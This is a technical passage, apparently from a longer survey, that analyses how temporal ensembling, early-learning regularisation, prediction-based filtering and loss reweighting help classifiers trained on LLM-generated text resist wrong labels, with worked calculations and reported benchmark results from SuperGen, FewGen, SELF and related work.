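Suppose a sentence pair is truly neutral but has the label "entailment". At step 100 the classifier gives it probabilities of 0.2 for entailment, 0.7 for neutral and 0.1 for contradiction. At step 200 they are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The averaged prediction is 0.31, 0.59 and 0.10, so it still clearly favours neutral.

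Older predictions lose weight fairly quickly. By the tenth update, the latest prediction has a weight of 22 per cent and the first one only 3 per cent. FewGen used $\gamma = 0.9$ and updated every 200 steps, so a prediction takes about 1,300 steps to lose half its weight, compared with about 300 in SuperGen.

### The loss and its mixed target

Both experiments add a penalty to the cross-entropy loss:

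$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_j q_j \log p_j + \lambda \sum_j \bar{z}_j \log\frac{\bar{z}_j}{p_j}$$

Here $q$ is the smoothed label and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current prediction to the averaged one. It is zero when the two are equal and grows as they become more different.

Between updates $\bar{z}$ is constant, which makes the loss easy to simplify. Splitting the logarithm and collecting the terms that contain $p$ gives

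$$\mathcal{L} = -(1+\lambda)\sum_j m_j \log p_j + \text{constant}, \qquad m = \frac{q + \lambda\bar{z}}{1+\lambda}$$

The penalised loss is thus $1+\lambda$ times the cross-entropy with a new target $m$, which is a weighted average of the smoothed label and the classifier's past predictions. The smoothed label has a weight of 1/11 at $\lambda = 10$, the highest value in SuperGen, and 1/21 at $\lambda = 20$, the value used in FewGen.

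SuperGen reached its highest weight gradually. Following Laine and Aila, Meng and colleagues set

$$\lambda(t) = 10\,e^{-5(1-t/10)^2}$$

for the first ten updates. The tenth comes at step 1,000 of 1,125, so the full weight applies only to the last ninth of the run. The table shows the effect on the mislabelled sentence pair if its averaged prediction stays at 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The smoothed label is 0.90 for entailment and 0.05 for each of the others.

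| Step | $\lambda$ | Share of the target from the given label | Target for entailment (given label) | Target for neutral (true class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 85% | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 1.65 | 38% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 500 | 2.87 | 26% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 700 | 6.38 | 14% | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9% | 0.26 | 0.64 |

The target gives more weight to the wrong label than to the true class until about step 400, when this reverses. By then the classifier has made one full pass through the 6,000 texts, which takes 375 steps.

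The penalty's weight starts low and rises slowly because predictions from the first few hundred steps can be poor, and a strong penalty would preserve them. In Laine and Aila's experiments, raising the weight too quickly often left the network stuck in a state where it classified nothing meaningfully. They raised it to its full value over the first 80 of 300 training passes.

### How long the penalty delays memorisation

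The averaged prediction is not really constant, because every update moves it towards the current prediction. The slope of the loss with respect to the score of label $j$ is

$$(p_j - q_j) + \lambda(p_j - \bar{z}_j)$$

When the prediction equals its average, the second term is zero and the given label has the same effect as it would without the penalty. The prediction moves towards the label until the penalty balances this effect. At the next update, the average moves towards the prediction, which weakens the penalty and lets the prediction move a little further. The prediction settles only when both terms are zero, which requires $p = \bar{z} = q$, so the classifier ends up reproducing the given label even if it is wrong. The penalty can therefore slow memorisation but not prevent it.

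A rough calculation shows how much time it gains. Suppose that the classifier always reaches its mixed target before the next update, that other texts have no influence on this prediction, and that the text stays in training. (SuperGen also drops texts whose average disagrees with their label, so many mislabelled texts would leave training before this matters.) Once the bias correction has faded, each update closes a fixed share of the distance between the average and the smoothed label:

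$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1+\lambda} = \frac{0.2}{11} = \frac{1}{55}$$

If the average starts at 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the prediction for entailment overtakes the one for neutral after about 20 updates, or 2,000 steps, but SuperGen trains for only 1,125 steps. With FewGen's settings, the share is 1/210, and the prediction for the wrong label becomes the largest after about 17,000 steps, nearly three times the length of the run.

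Because SuperGen increases $\lambda$ gradually, the result depends heavily on the first few hundred steps. If the averaged prediction for the pair is still 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 at step 500, the same calculation with the actual weights ends with 0.52 for neutral and 0.39 for entailment. If the classifier follows the mixed target from step 300, the calculation ends with 0.53 for entailment and 0.39 for neutral. It probably can't follow the target that quickly, because it sees each text only once in the first pass. But if many similar texts have the same wrong label, the averages contain the mistake from the beginning, and the penalty helps to preserve it.

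### Early-learning regularisation

Liu and colleagues, who proved that early learning and memorisation occur even in linear models, tested a Kullback–Leibler penalty of this kind and rejected it. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent label noise. With a small $\lambda$, the classifier memorised the wrong labels much as it did without a penalty. A larger $\lambda$ delayed memorisation, but the classifier overfitted its own early estimates, including the wrong ones, and later memorised the wrong labels too.

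Their explanation starts from the same slope. When the classifier becomes more confident about a correctly labelled image, its prediction rises above the average, and the penalty pushes it back down. This weakens learning from correct labels, although that learning should become stronger to outweigh the effect of the wrong ones.

They replaced the penalty with one based on the overlap between the prediction and the average:

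$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ELR}} = -\sum_j y_j \log p_j + \lambda\log\left(1 - \sum_j p_j\bar{z}_j\right)$$

Here $y$ is the one-hot label. Since the logarithm falls as the overlap grows, minimising this loss, called early-learning regularisation, makes the classifier more confident in the class that its past predictions favoured. The slope with respect to the score of label $j$ is

$$p_j - y_j + \lambda g_j, \qquad g_j = \frac{p_j\left(\sum_k p_k\bar{z}_k - \bar{z}_j\right)}{1 - \sum_k p_k\bar{z}_k}$$

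The sign of $g_j$ depends on whether the average for label $j$ is above or below the overlap $\sum_k p_k\bar{z}_k$, not on how the current prediction compares with its own average, so the term still affects training when the prediction and the average are equal. For the mislabelled pair, let the prediction and the average both be 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and let $\lambda$ be 3, the value that Liu and colleagues used for symmetric noise on CIFAR-10.

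| | Entailment (given label) | Neutral (true class) | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope from the one-hot label | −0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Added by the Kullback–Leibler penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Added by early-learning regularisation | 0.44 | −0.73 | 0.29 |
| Total with early-learning regularisation | −0.36 | −0.03 | 0.39 |

The new term cuts the pull towards entailment by more than half and cancels the push away from neutral. For a correctly labelled text, the term adds to the label's pull, so the text still contributes to training after the classifier has learned it.

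The results on photographs were much better than with ordinary training. The table gives the percentage of test images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly, averaged over five runs.

| Collection | Loss | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise | 40% asymmetric noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 87.0 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 53.8 | 80.1 |
| | Early-learning regularisation | 91.2 | 89.2 | 86.1 | 73.9 | 90.1 |
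| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 58.7 | 48.2 | 37.4 | 18.1 | 42.7 |
| | Early-learning regularisation | 74.2 | 68.3 | 59.3 | 29.8 | 73.3 |

The method needs both the averaging and the penalty. When Liu and colleagues used only the latest prediction as the target, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 60 per cent noise fell to 38 per cent. Averaging without the penalty also failed, because the averages eventually fitted the wrong labels.

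Galatolo, Nilsson and colleagues (2021) repeated part of the experiment in a student project, *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data*. The method reached 84.9 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent label noise, against 72.3 per cent with cross-entropy. Their baseline was about 15 points below that of Liu and colleagues, which probably inflates the gain. Without added noise, the method gained 5 points on CIFAR-10 but lost nearly 2 on CIFAR-100. The gain on clean labels suggests that the term also works as a general regulariser.

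### Does the objection apply to short fine-tuning?

Liu and colleagues trained their network from random weights for 120 passes. Under the simplifications used above, with their momentum of 0.7 and a weight of 10, a Kullback–Leibler penalty would keep the network from fitting a wrong label for only about 11 passes, so it is unsurprising that their network eventually memorised the labels. SuperGen makes 3 passes. FewGen's 6,000 steps amount to 6 to 10 passes, with a heavier penalty and a slower average. Eventual memorisation is therefore a weak objection for either experiment.

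Laine and Aila's success with random labels over 300 passes is consistent with this. They usually set the maximum weight of their penalty to 30, but raised it to 300 for the random-label test and to 3,000 when at least half of the labels were random. A weight that large makes the average drift very slowly. Randomly altering the images probably helped too.

The complaint about overfitting early estimates is more serious for short runs. With a $\lambda$ of 10 or 20, nearly all of the target comes from past predictions, and a short run gives the classifier little time to correct them. This is less of a problem for FewGen than for SuperGen because FewGen's classifier has already learned from real examples when the averaging begins. Early-learning regularisation also has this problem because it makes the classifier more confident in whatever it predicted early on.

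In an experiment closer to ordinary fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on Clothing1M, a set of a million shop photographs with an estimated 38.5 per cent of wrong labels. Early-learning regularisation scored 72.9 per cent, against 69.1 for cross-entropy. The wrong labels came from real shop descriptions, so the result is more relevant to generated data than results from randomly flipped labels. But the run was so short that each photograph came up only about 1.3 times on average. For most photographs, the "average" was therefore little more than the current prediction, and rewarding overlap with that just rewards confidence. The gain supports the loss but is only weak evidence that remembering past predictions helps. It would be more informative to compare this penalty with one that uses only the current prediction, on generated text and with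 everything else unchanged.

### Removing temporal ensembling from SuperGen and FewGen

Meng and colleagues reran both experiments without the penalty. As before, the MNLI scores are for the first test set, while the averages use both test sets.

| Task | SuperGen | SuperGen without temporal ensembling | FewGen | FewGen without temporal ensembling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.3 | 62.0 | 75.7 | 72.2 |
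| QQP | 66.1 | 63.9 | 71.5 | 65.8 |
| QNLI | 73.3 | 72.4 | 76.3 | 75.1 |
| SST-2 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 93.1 | 92.1 |
| CoLA | 32.7 | 23.5 | 40.0 | 33.9 |
| RTE | 65.3 | 63.5 | 71.2 | 66.6 |
| MRPC | 82.2 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 80.4 |
| Average | 69.4 | 65.3 | 72.8 | 69.6 |

Without temporal ensembling, every score falls, by an average of 4.1 points for SuperGen and 3.2 for FewGen. Removing label smoothing lowers SuperGen's average by about as much, mainly because of CoLA, but lowers FewGen's by only half a point. Temporal ensembling is therefore the more dependable of the two, although several of the differences are smaller than the spread between runs.

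The 10-point loss on MNLI is partly due to less stable training. The standard deviation over SuperGen's five random seeds was 0.5 points with temporal ensembling and 4.6 points without it. Some of the runs without it evidently went much worse than others, and someone who trains a classifier only once can't tell whether that run was a bad one.

Whether the benefit comes from resisting wrong labels is less clear. In FewGen, the judge model rejected about 40 per cent of the QNLI labels and about 10 per cent of the QQP labels, yet removing temporal ensembling lowered the score by 1.2 points on QNLI and 5.7 on QQP. If wrong labels were the main reason, QNLI should have lost more. On some tasks, temporal ensembling may help more by holding the classifier to what it learned from the real examples, or by keeping it from fitting the style of the generated texts.

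The averages also control which texts stay in training, which makes the ablation harder to interpret. Meng and colleagues describe SuperGen's ablation as a change to the loss, but they don't state whether the filter kept running. If it stopped too, its removal caused part of the drop in accuracy. CoLA avoids this ambiguity because SuperGen set the filter threshold to zero for that task, which kept every sentence. The CoLA score still fell by 9.2 points without the penalty. The standard deviations over five seeds were 5.5 and 7.0, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it is the best evidence that the penalty helps by itself.

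### Averaging the weights instead

*Robust Temporal Ensembling for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Brown, Schifferer and DiPietro, 2021) averages the network's weights over training steps instead of its predictions. The averaged network classifies the original image, and the penalty keeps the current network's predictions for several altered copies close to the averaged network's prediction. Each target reflects what the network has learned from all images up to that step, whereas a stored average of predictions for one image changes only when a new prediction for that image is added.

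They also replaced cross-entropy with a loss that gives less weight to improbable labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_q = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}$$

In this formula $p_y$ is the probability of the given label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1, not the smoothed label. As $q$ approaches 0, the loss becomes cross-entropy. The loss's slope is that of cross-entropy multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$. With $q = 0.5$, the pull towards the wrong label in the mislabelled pair falls from 0.8 to 0.36, while a correct label with a probability of 0.9 keeps 95 per cent of its pull. The loss therefore corrects an imbalance that label smoothing does not.

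With 80 per cent wrong labels on CIFAR-10, the full method reached 93.1 per cent accuracy, against 59.7 for cross-entropy. When Brown and colleagues removed the components one at a time, accuracy fell to 61.9 per cent without the penalty that compares the two networks and to 76.1 with cross-entropy in place of the robust loss. In a version with two altered copies per image, averaging the weights raised accuracy from 67.2 to 91.9 per cent. Liu and colleagues gained less from averaging the weights, going from 72.5 to 76.5 per cent at the same nominal noise level.

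Like other defences against label noise, temporal ensembling works less well once a wrong label becomes the most common one for a class. When the errors followed the typical confusions of a small image classifier, accuracy fell from 94.0 per cent at 60 per cent noise to 80.6 per cent at 65 per cent noise. At the higher rate, more cars than trucks carried the label "truck", so "truck" had become the most common label for cars.

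Brown and colleagues tested only images and left language for future work. Applying their method to text could be hard, because it needs altered copies of each example that stay in the same class. A flipped photograph of a truck still shows a truck, but changing one word in FewGen's "cop-out" review turned criticism into praise. Averaging the weights needs no altered copies, so that part is easier to try on text.

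Delora, the 2025 method that detects wrong labels with two adapters, applies a related idea to a language model. It constrains the "clean" adapter's weights directly, with a growing penalty on changes to them, so it doesn't need to store predictions.

### Settings and cost

The drift calculation gives a rough guide to the settings. The average would move most of the way to the given label in $(1+\lambda)/(1-\gamma)$ updates. This is 55 updates for SuperGen and 210 for FewGen, but their runs contain only 11 and 30. Longer training needs a higher $\lambda$ or $\gamma$, or less frequent updates, to keep a similar margin. All three changes make it harder for the classifier to correct its early mistakes, so the settings are best chosen using real examples.

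When there are no real examples, SuperGen's momentum of 0.8, final weight of 10 and about three passes are a sensible start. Increasing the weight gradually matters most with these settings, because the first averages come from a classifier that has seen only 1,600 generated texts.

The stored averages take almost no memory, but FewGen needs extra predictions to update them. Laine and Aila reused the predictions that training produced anyway, whereas FewGen classifies all of its generated texts every 200 steps. On a two-label task, that means 10,000 predictions for every 3,200 texts it trains on. A training step takes roughly three times as much computing as a prediction on the same text, so the extra predictions about double the computing needed for training. This is usually manageable for a classifier of this size. With a much larger set of generated texts, updating each average when its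 text comes up in training would avoid the extra predictions.

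## Filtering during training: dropping examples the averaged prediction disagrees with

The averages that temporal ensembling stores also decide which texts the classifier trains on. In SuperGen and FewGen, a text stays in the training set only while its averaged prediction gives the given label $y$ more than the filter threshold $\delta$, which is 0.8 in both experiments:

$$\bar{z}_y > \delta$$

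SuperGen applies this test every 100 steps and FewGen every 200. Before the first test, the classifier trains on every generated example. The first test would drop the neutral sentence pair labelled "entailment", which has a probability of 0.2 for that label.

In SuperGen, a dropped text can return to the training set. Meng and colleagues' pseudocode rebuilds the set at every update from all 6,000 selected texts, not just those that passed the previous test. The classifier keeps learning from the remaining texts, so its prediction for a dropped one can change. Suppose the prediction for a correctly labelled text is 0.5 at the first update and 0.9 at each later one. The average is 0.72 at the second update, 0.795 at the third and 0.83 at the fourth, so the text returns at step 400. Later in training, when the average contains more old predictions, the same recovery takes seven updates, or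 more than half of the run.

It is less clear whether dropped texts can return in FewGen. Meng and colleagues write that they update the averaged predictions for all generated texts, which would allow dropped texts to return. But their pseudocode removes noisy texts from the collection it updates, so dropped texts would get no more updates. Since FewGen otherwise follows SuperGen's procedure, dropped texts probably return in FewGen too.

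Once filtering starts, the temporal-ensembling penalty can no longer pull a text towards a class other than its given label. A dropped text is left out of the whole loss, including the penalty. For each text that stays, the averaged prediction and the smoothed label both assign the given label a probability of at least 0.8, so the mixed target does too. The penalty then only steadies predictions for labels the classifier already accepts.

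### Two other rules

Nguyen, Mummadi and colleagues (2019), in *SELF*, keep a label whenever it is the most probable class in the averaged prediction, however low its probability. They worked with photographs and trained in rounds:

1. Train the network on all the labels until its accuracy on a validation set stops improving.
2. Predict the class of every training image and add the predictions to the moving averages.
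3. Return to the original labels and remove each one that is not the top class in its image's average.
4. Train on the remaining labels, and keep the other images in training without their labels.
5. Repeat until a round no longer improves validation accuracy.

Images without labels still affect training through a second loss, which keeps the network's predictions close to those of a copy with averaged weights. The third step starts from the original labels, so a label removed in one round can return in the next. Nguyen and colleagues average the predictions because those for mislabelled images fluctuate. If a cat is labelled "tiger", training on the other cat images moves the prediction towards "cat" and training on the wrong label moves it back towards "tiger", so a single prediction may happen to match the wrong label.

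*Towards Zero-Label Language Learning* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) trains a classifier on generated text and filters the examples with a rule called noisy label annealing. At step $t$, the rule removes an example if the classifier's top class differs from the given label and has a probability above a threshold $\mu_t$. The threshold starts at 0.9, because the classifier is unreliable early on, and falls gradually to $1/K$ for $K$ classes. The top class nearly always has a probability above $1/K$, so by the end any disagreement is enough to remove an example. The rule is then the same as SELF's, except that it uses the current prediction instead of an average.

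The table applies the rules to sentence pairs labelled "entailment", assuming that the averaged and current predictions are the same.

| Entailment / neutral / contradiction | SuperGen and FewGen | SELF | Annealing, threshold 0.9 | Annealing, threshold 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 / 0.10 / 0.05 | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| 0.50 / 0.45 / 0.05 | drop | keep | keep | keep |
| 0.40 / 0.55 / 0.05 | drop | drop | keep | drop |
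| 0.04 / 0.95 / 0.01 | drop | drop | drop | drop |

Only SuperGen's rule drops the ambiguous pair in the second row. This loses a difficult example the classifier could have learned from if the pair is an entailment, but the other rules keep a wrong label if it is neutral. A generator that confuses neighbouring classes will produce many pairs of both kinds. A strict rule does less harm with generated data, because the generator can produce more texts to replace the dropped ones.

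Even SELF's rule, which keeps a label only if it matches the top predicted class, can be too strict. On ImageNet, where one photograph may show several objects, this rule would have removed too many correct labels, so Nguyen and colleagues kept a label if it was among the top five predicted classes.

### What the experiments found

Nguyen and colleagues tested the filter separately from the rest of their method, using a 26-layer network and symmetric noise. The table gives the percentage of test photographs classified correctly.

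| Training | CIFAR-10, 40% noise | CIFAR-10, 80% noise | CIFAR-100, 40% noise | CIFAR-100, 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.2 | 41.4 | 53.2 | 19.9 |
| Filter only | 87.4 | 49.6 | 61.4 | 23.4 |
| Averaged weights only | 93.7 | 52.5 | 65.9 | 26.3 |
| Averaged weights and filter, without averaged predictions | 93.8 | 57.4 | 71.7 | 38.6 |
| Full method | 93.7 | 69.9 | 72.0 | 42.1 |

The filter alone added 3.5 to 8.2 points, and averaging the weights alone added more in every column. With 40 per cent noise on CIFAR-10, adding the filter to averaged weights gave no further gain. Averaging the predictions made a large difference only at 80 per cent noise. At 40 per cent, which is closer to what a poor generator produces, it changed the result by no more than 0.3 points. Averaged weights had already made the predictions steadier in those runs, so averaging the predictions may matter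 more when the filter is used without averaged weights.

Keeping the rejected images as unlabelled data also helped most when there were many of them. Deleting them instead lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on CIFAR-100 at 40 per cent noise, and by 9.9 and 6.6 points at 80 per cent. The benefit would probably be smaller for generated text, because rejected texts share the generator's style with all the others, whereas rejected photographs are still real photographs.

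SELF did less well when label errors followed a pattern. When Nguyen and colleagues moved 40 per cent of CIFAR-100 labels to the next class in the list, a ResNet-34 trained with SELF reached 53.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 42.7 per cent for ordinary training. Liu and colleagues' early-learning regularisation reached 73.3 per cent with the same kind of network and noise. The filter evidently separated correct labels from wrong ones poorly, even though the correct label was still the most common one in each class.

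Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 80 per cent noise rose from 69.9 to 79.9 per cent when the validation set was 1,000 correctly labelled photographs. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that most of the loss at this noise level came from using a validation set as noisy as the training data. This is a good reason to use real examples, if there are any, to decide when to stop filtering.

The evidence from generated text is more direct, but the gains are smaller. Wang and colleagues showed a large language model real, unlabelled reviews and asked it to write a new one with a given sentiment. They generated 10,000 texts per class for sentiment tasks and 1,000 per class for DBpedia, where the task is to classify Wikipedia articles by topic. They trained BERT-large as the classifier on the generated texts and also on real unlabelled texts.

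| Task | Without annealing | With annealing |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb, film reviews, 2 classes | 95.95 | 96.29 |
| Yelp, 2 classes | 98.22 | 98.38 |
| Yelp, 5 classes | 69.05 | 69.31 |
| Amazon, 2 classes | 97.02 | 97.24 |
| Amazon, 5 classes | 64.54 | 64.88 |
| DBpedia, topics | 96.47 | 99.21 |
| Average | 86.88 | 87.55 |

On DBpedia, annealing removed more than three quarters of the classifier's errors and brought its accuracy close to the 99.36 per cent that BERT-large reaches with human labels, but the five sentiment tasks gained only 0.16 to 0.34 points each. Topics such as schools and companies are easy to tell apart, so when a classifier confidently disagrees with a topic label, the label is probably wrong. A three-star review looks much like a four-star one, so disagreement there is weaker evidence of a wrong label.

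Wang and colleagues also varied the final threshold on IMDb. Accuracy rose steadily as they lowered it, from 96.03 per cent at 0.8 to 96.29 per cent at 0.5. This suggests that stricter filtering helps, but the gain is only about a quarter of a percentage point, and they don't report how much accuracy varied between runs.

### How much cleaner the data becomes

The effect of a filter on label noise depends on two numbers: the share $a$ of correctly labelled texts that it keeps and the share $b$ of mislabelled ones. If a fraction $e$ of the labels was wrong before filtering, the fraction afterwards is

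$$e' = \frac{e\,b}{e\,b + (1-e)\,a}$$

The judge model rejected 27.7 per cent of FewGen's MNLI labels. At that rate, 10,000 texts include 7,230 with the right label and 2,770 with a wrong one. Suppose a filter keeps 80 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. These rates are assumptions, since neither SuperGen nor FewGen reports them. The filter leaves 5,784 texts with the right label and 831 with a wrong one, so 12.6 per cent of the remaining labels are wrong. Only the ratio of the two rates affects this share, $e'$. A filter that kept 40 and 15 per cent would also leave 12.6 per cent wrong, but with half as many texts.

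On cleaner data, the same filter discards more correctly labelled examples for each mislabelled one it removes. By the judge's figure, 6.8 per cent of the labels on FewGen's film reviews are wrong. At that rate, the filter cuts the share of wrong labels to 2.7 per cent, but it discards 1,864 correctly labelled reviews along with 476 mislabelled ones, or about four to one. On the MNLI figures, it discards only three correctly labelled texts for every four mislabelled ones.

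Filtering also makes the classifier train on each remaining text more often, because the number of training steps is fixed. FewGen trains for 6,000 steps of 16 texts, which is 9.6 passes over 10,000 texts but 14.5 passes over the 6,615 left after filtering in the MNLI example. The filter removes 70 per cent of the mislabelled texts, but the number of times the classifier trains on a wrong label falls by only 55 per cent. Each remaining wrong label is repeated about 50 per cent more often, which makes it easier to memorise. Shortening training in proportion to the number of texts left would avoid this.

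### How smoothing limits the threshold

Because training stops raising a prediction at its smoothed target, label smoothing puts a ceiling of $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/L$ on the averages for a task with $L$ labels. At $\varepsilon = 0.15$ this is 0.925 for two labels and 0.90 for three, so a threshold of 0.8 leaves only a small margin. With a threshold of 0.9 on a three-label task, even a text that the classifier has learned perfectly would not pass, and the filter could empty the training set. To avoid this, the smoothing strength must satisfy

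$$\varepsilon < (1-\delta)\,\frac{L}{L-1}$$

For $\delta = 0.8$, the limit is 0.4 with two labels and 0.3 with three, and it approaches 0.2 when there are many.

Wrong labels further lower the highest probability the classifier learns to assign. With this smoothing, a classifier that has learned only general rules from film reviews with 20 per cent wrong labels settles at a probability of 0.755 for the correct label. That is below the threshold of 0.8, so the filter would drop correctly and incorrectly labelled reviews alike. If errors are spread evenly over the texts, this happens from about 15 per cent wrong labels with two classes and 12 per cent with three. FewGen's MNLI labels probably contained more errors than that, but training still worked, likely because the errors were concentrated in unclear texts and the clear ones scored well above 0.8.

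The first test is the riskiest, especially in SuperGen, where the classifier has trained on only 1,600 generated texts by then. If it still gives most correct labels a probability of only 0.7, the filter removes most of the training set at step 100. Recording how many texts of each label the filter keeps at every update would show whether this happens. Starting the filter later or with a lower threshold would help. Keeping a fixed share of each label's texts, such as the 70 per cent with the highest averages, would also work, because that can never empty the set.

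### Errors the filter keeps

Filtering can catch a wrong label only if the classifier has learned a better rule than the one that produced the label. Suppose the data contains 100 pairs in which the first sentence is a bare list and the second adds something new. The correct label for all of them is "neutral", but the generator labelled 90 "entailment" and only 10 "neutral". A classifier that learns the average label for such pairs gives entailment a probability of about 0.82 after smoothing. The filter then keeps the 90 wrong labels and drops the 10 correct ones, which raises the share of wrong labels from 90 to 100 per cent.

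Isolated mistakes can grow in a similar way. After filtering, nearly every remaining label agrees with the classifier, so further training makes it more confident in its existing predictions. Its agreement with its training labels approaches 100 per cent whether or not those predictions are right, so that figure doesn't show that the filter works. Nguyen and colleagues expect the opposite process to dominate, in which the network learns enough from easy examples to recognise harder ones later. This can happen if the early predictions are mostly correct, which is more likely when the classifier is first trained on real examples.

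The filter is most likely to drop difficult and rare texts by mistake. A generator's errors are not random and are most common in borderline texts. Nguyen and colleagues' argument that the correct labels left after filtering will represent the whole data set may therefore not apply, because it requires sufficiently random noise. Filtering can also create a class imbalance that grows during training. If a filter keeps 90 per cent of positive reviews and 50 per cent of negative ones, a balanced set becomes 64 per cent positive. The classifier then leans towards "positive", which lowers the average score for "negative" on the negative reviews, so the filter removes more of them. A separate threshold for each class, as in confident learning, would counteract this.

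Meng and colleagues switched the filter off for CoLA in SuperGen by setting $\delta$ to 0. They explain that they had deliberately made half of the CoLA sentences ungrammatical, so these didn't need filtering out. This explanation isn't entirely convincing, because the filter tests whether a label fits, not whether a sentence is well written. A random string of words labelled "ungrammatical" should pass easily. FewGen used a threshold of 0.8, with no stated exception for CoLA, and scored 40.0 on that task against SuperGen's 32.7. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to credit the filter for the higher score, but the task was clearly still learnable with the filter on.

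### The missing ablation

Neither SuperGen nor FewGen includes a run with only the filter removed. FewGen's ablation of temporal ensembling is as ambiguous as SuperGen's, so SuperGen's CoLA result is still the only one that isolates the penalty.

The experiments with SELF and noisy label annealing only partly fill the gap, because neither tested the strictest of the three rules, a threshold on the probability of the given label. Four runs would settle the question for any given task: one with both the penalty and the filter, one with only the penalty, one with only the filter, and one with neither.

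### Lower weights instead of removal

A filter treats a text with an average of 0.79 very differently from one with 0.81. Weighting avoids this by multiplying each text's loss by a number that reflects how trustworthy its label seems. The formula for $e'$ also applies to weights if $a$ and $b$ are the average weights of correctly and incorrectly labelled texts. Average weights of 0.8 and 0.3 would reduce the wrongly labelled texts' share of the total weight from 27.7 to 12.6 per cent without dropping any text.

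Nguyen and colleagues object that a classifier may still learn from a wrong label that has a low weight. In the earlier example of 1,000 film reviews, the mislabelled reviews eventually have ten times as much total influence on the classifier as the correctly labelled ones, so a weight of 0.1 would only make the two groups equal. With any weight above zero, the loss is also still lowest when the classifier reproduces the wrong label. Weighting therefore delays memorisation, much as temporal ensembling does, and the delay may be enough if training lasts only a few passes.

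Someone has to choose the weights, and many methods learn them by checking which ones reduce the loss on a clean validation set. Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, reduce this to three numbers for the whole data set and allow the validation set to be noisy. Let $s_y$ be the current probability of the given label and $s_{\max}$ that of the top class. The weight is

$$W = \sigma(\alpha s_y - s_{\max}) + \sigma(s_{\max} - \beta s_y) + e^{-(\kappa s_y - s_{\max})^2/2}$$

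where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The three terms are meant for easy, hard and moderately difficult examples. After each training step, the method adjusts $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\kappa$ to lower the weighted loss on a batch of validation examples, subject to $\alpha \ge \kappa \ge \beta \ge 1$.

The weight is always positive, so no example is dropped entirely, but wrong labels can also get a large weight. With all three parameters at 1, the mislabelled pair with $s_y = 0.2$ and $s_{\max} = 0.7$ has a weight of 1.88, and a correctly labelled text with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 2.00. With $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\kappa$ at 10, 2 and 6, the mislabelled pair has the larger weight, 2.24 against 1.29. Moturu and colleagues report better accuracy on photographs and medical images, especially with heavy noise. However, the formula doesn't guarantee that wrong labels will lose influence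 when a classifier is trained on generated text, so this has to be confirmed on the validation examples.

Nguyen and colleagues' comparison also gives little support for learning the weights given to training examples. On CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent label noise, an earlier method that learned these weights from 1,000 correctly labelled images reached 86.9 per cent accuracy, while random weights reached 86.6. SELF reached 95.1 with the same number of correctly labelled images, though much of its advantage came from averaging the model's weights and using unlabelled images.

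### Filtering one kind of error

In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) found that which disagreements to filter can matter more than whether to filter. The task was to mark names in a text, such as those of diseases and chemicals, by labelling every token. They trained a small model, DistilBERT, on real texts labelled by large language models.

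Merdjanovska and colleagues filter only tokens on which the small model disagrees with the given label. They set the threshold by fitting two overlapping distributions to the model's confidence. As the formulas are written, the filter drops disagreements where the model is unsure and keeps those where it is confident, which is the reverse of noisy label annealing. The researchers applied the filter either to all disagreements or only to those that suggest a particular type of error. For each collection, the table gives F1 scores averaged over three sets of generated labels.

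| Collection | No filter | All disagreements | Suspected missed names only | Tokens labelled as names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR, diseases and chemicals | 69.6 | 64.4 | 70.7 | 68.8 |
| NoiseBench, news | 73.7 | 73.6 | 73.5 | 75.7 |
| OntoNotes, 18 types of name | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 56.6 |

Filtering all disagreements never helped, and on BC5CDR it lowered the score by 5 points. Filtering only one type of error helped on every collection, but the best type to filter varied. In BC5CDR, 49 to 63 per cent of the label errors were missed names, and filtering those worked best. In NoiseBench, missed names made up only 17 to 27 per cent of the errors, and it was better to filter disagreements on tokens that the language model had labelled as names. Most tokens are not part of any name, so a filter that treats all disagreements alike can easily discard many of the examples the model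 needs to learn the rare classes. This should be less of a problem for a text classifier with balanced classes.

The same idea would be easy to try on generated text. If a hand-checked sample shows that most errors are neutral pairs labelled "entailment", the filter could test only the pairs with that label and drop those the classifier predicts to be neutral. All pairs labelled "neutral" or "contradiction" would stay, including the difficult ones that a general threshold of 0.8 removes.

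## Keeping what was learned from the real examples

Temporal ensembling and the filter both rely on the classifier's own predictions, so they work better when the classifier has already learned something about the task. FewGen first trained its classifier on 32 real examples for most tasks and 48 for MNLI, then only on 10,000 or 15,000 generated texts.

Forgetting means that the later training on generated texts undoes what the model learned from the real examples. It happens because the same weights determine the predictions for all texts, while the second-stage loss includes only generated ones. A training step that lowers the loss on generated film reviews can therefore make the predictions for real reviews worse.

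FewGen trains the classifier on real examples for 1,000 steps of 4 or 8 examples each, then on generated texts for 6,000 steps of 16, so it processes 12 to 24 times as many generated texts as real ones. In the second stage, Meng and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the classifier, to between a quarter and a half of its first-stage value. This should slow forgetting, but they don't report a run without the cut.

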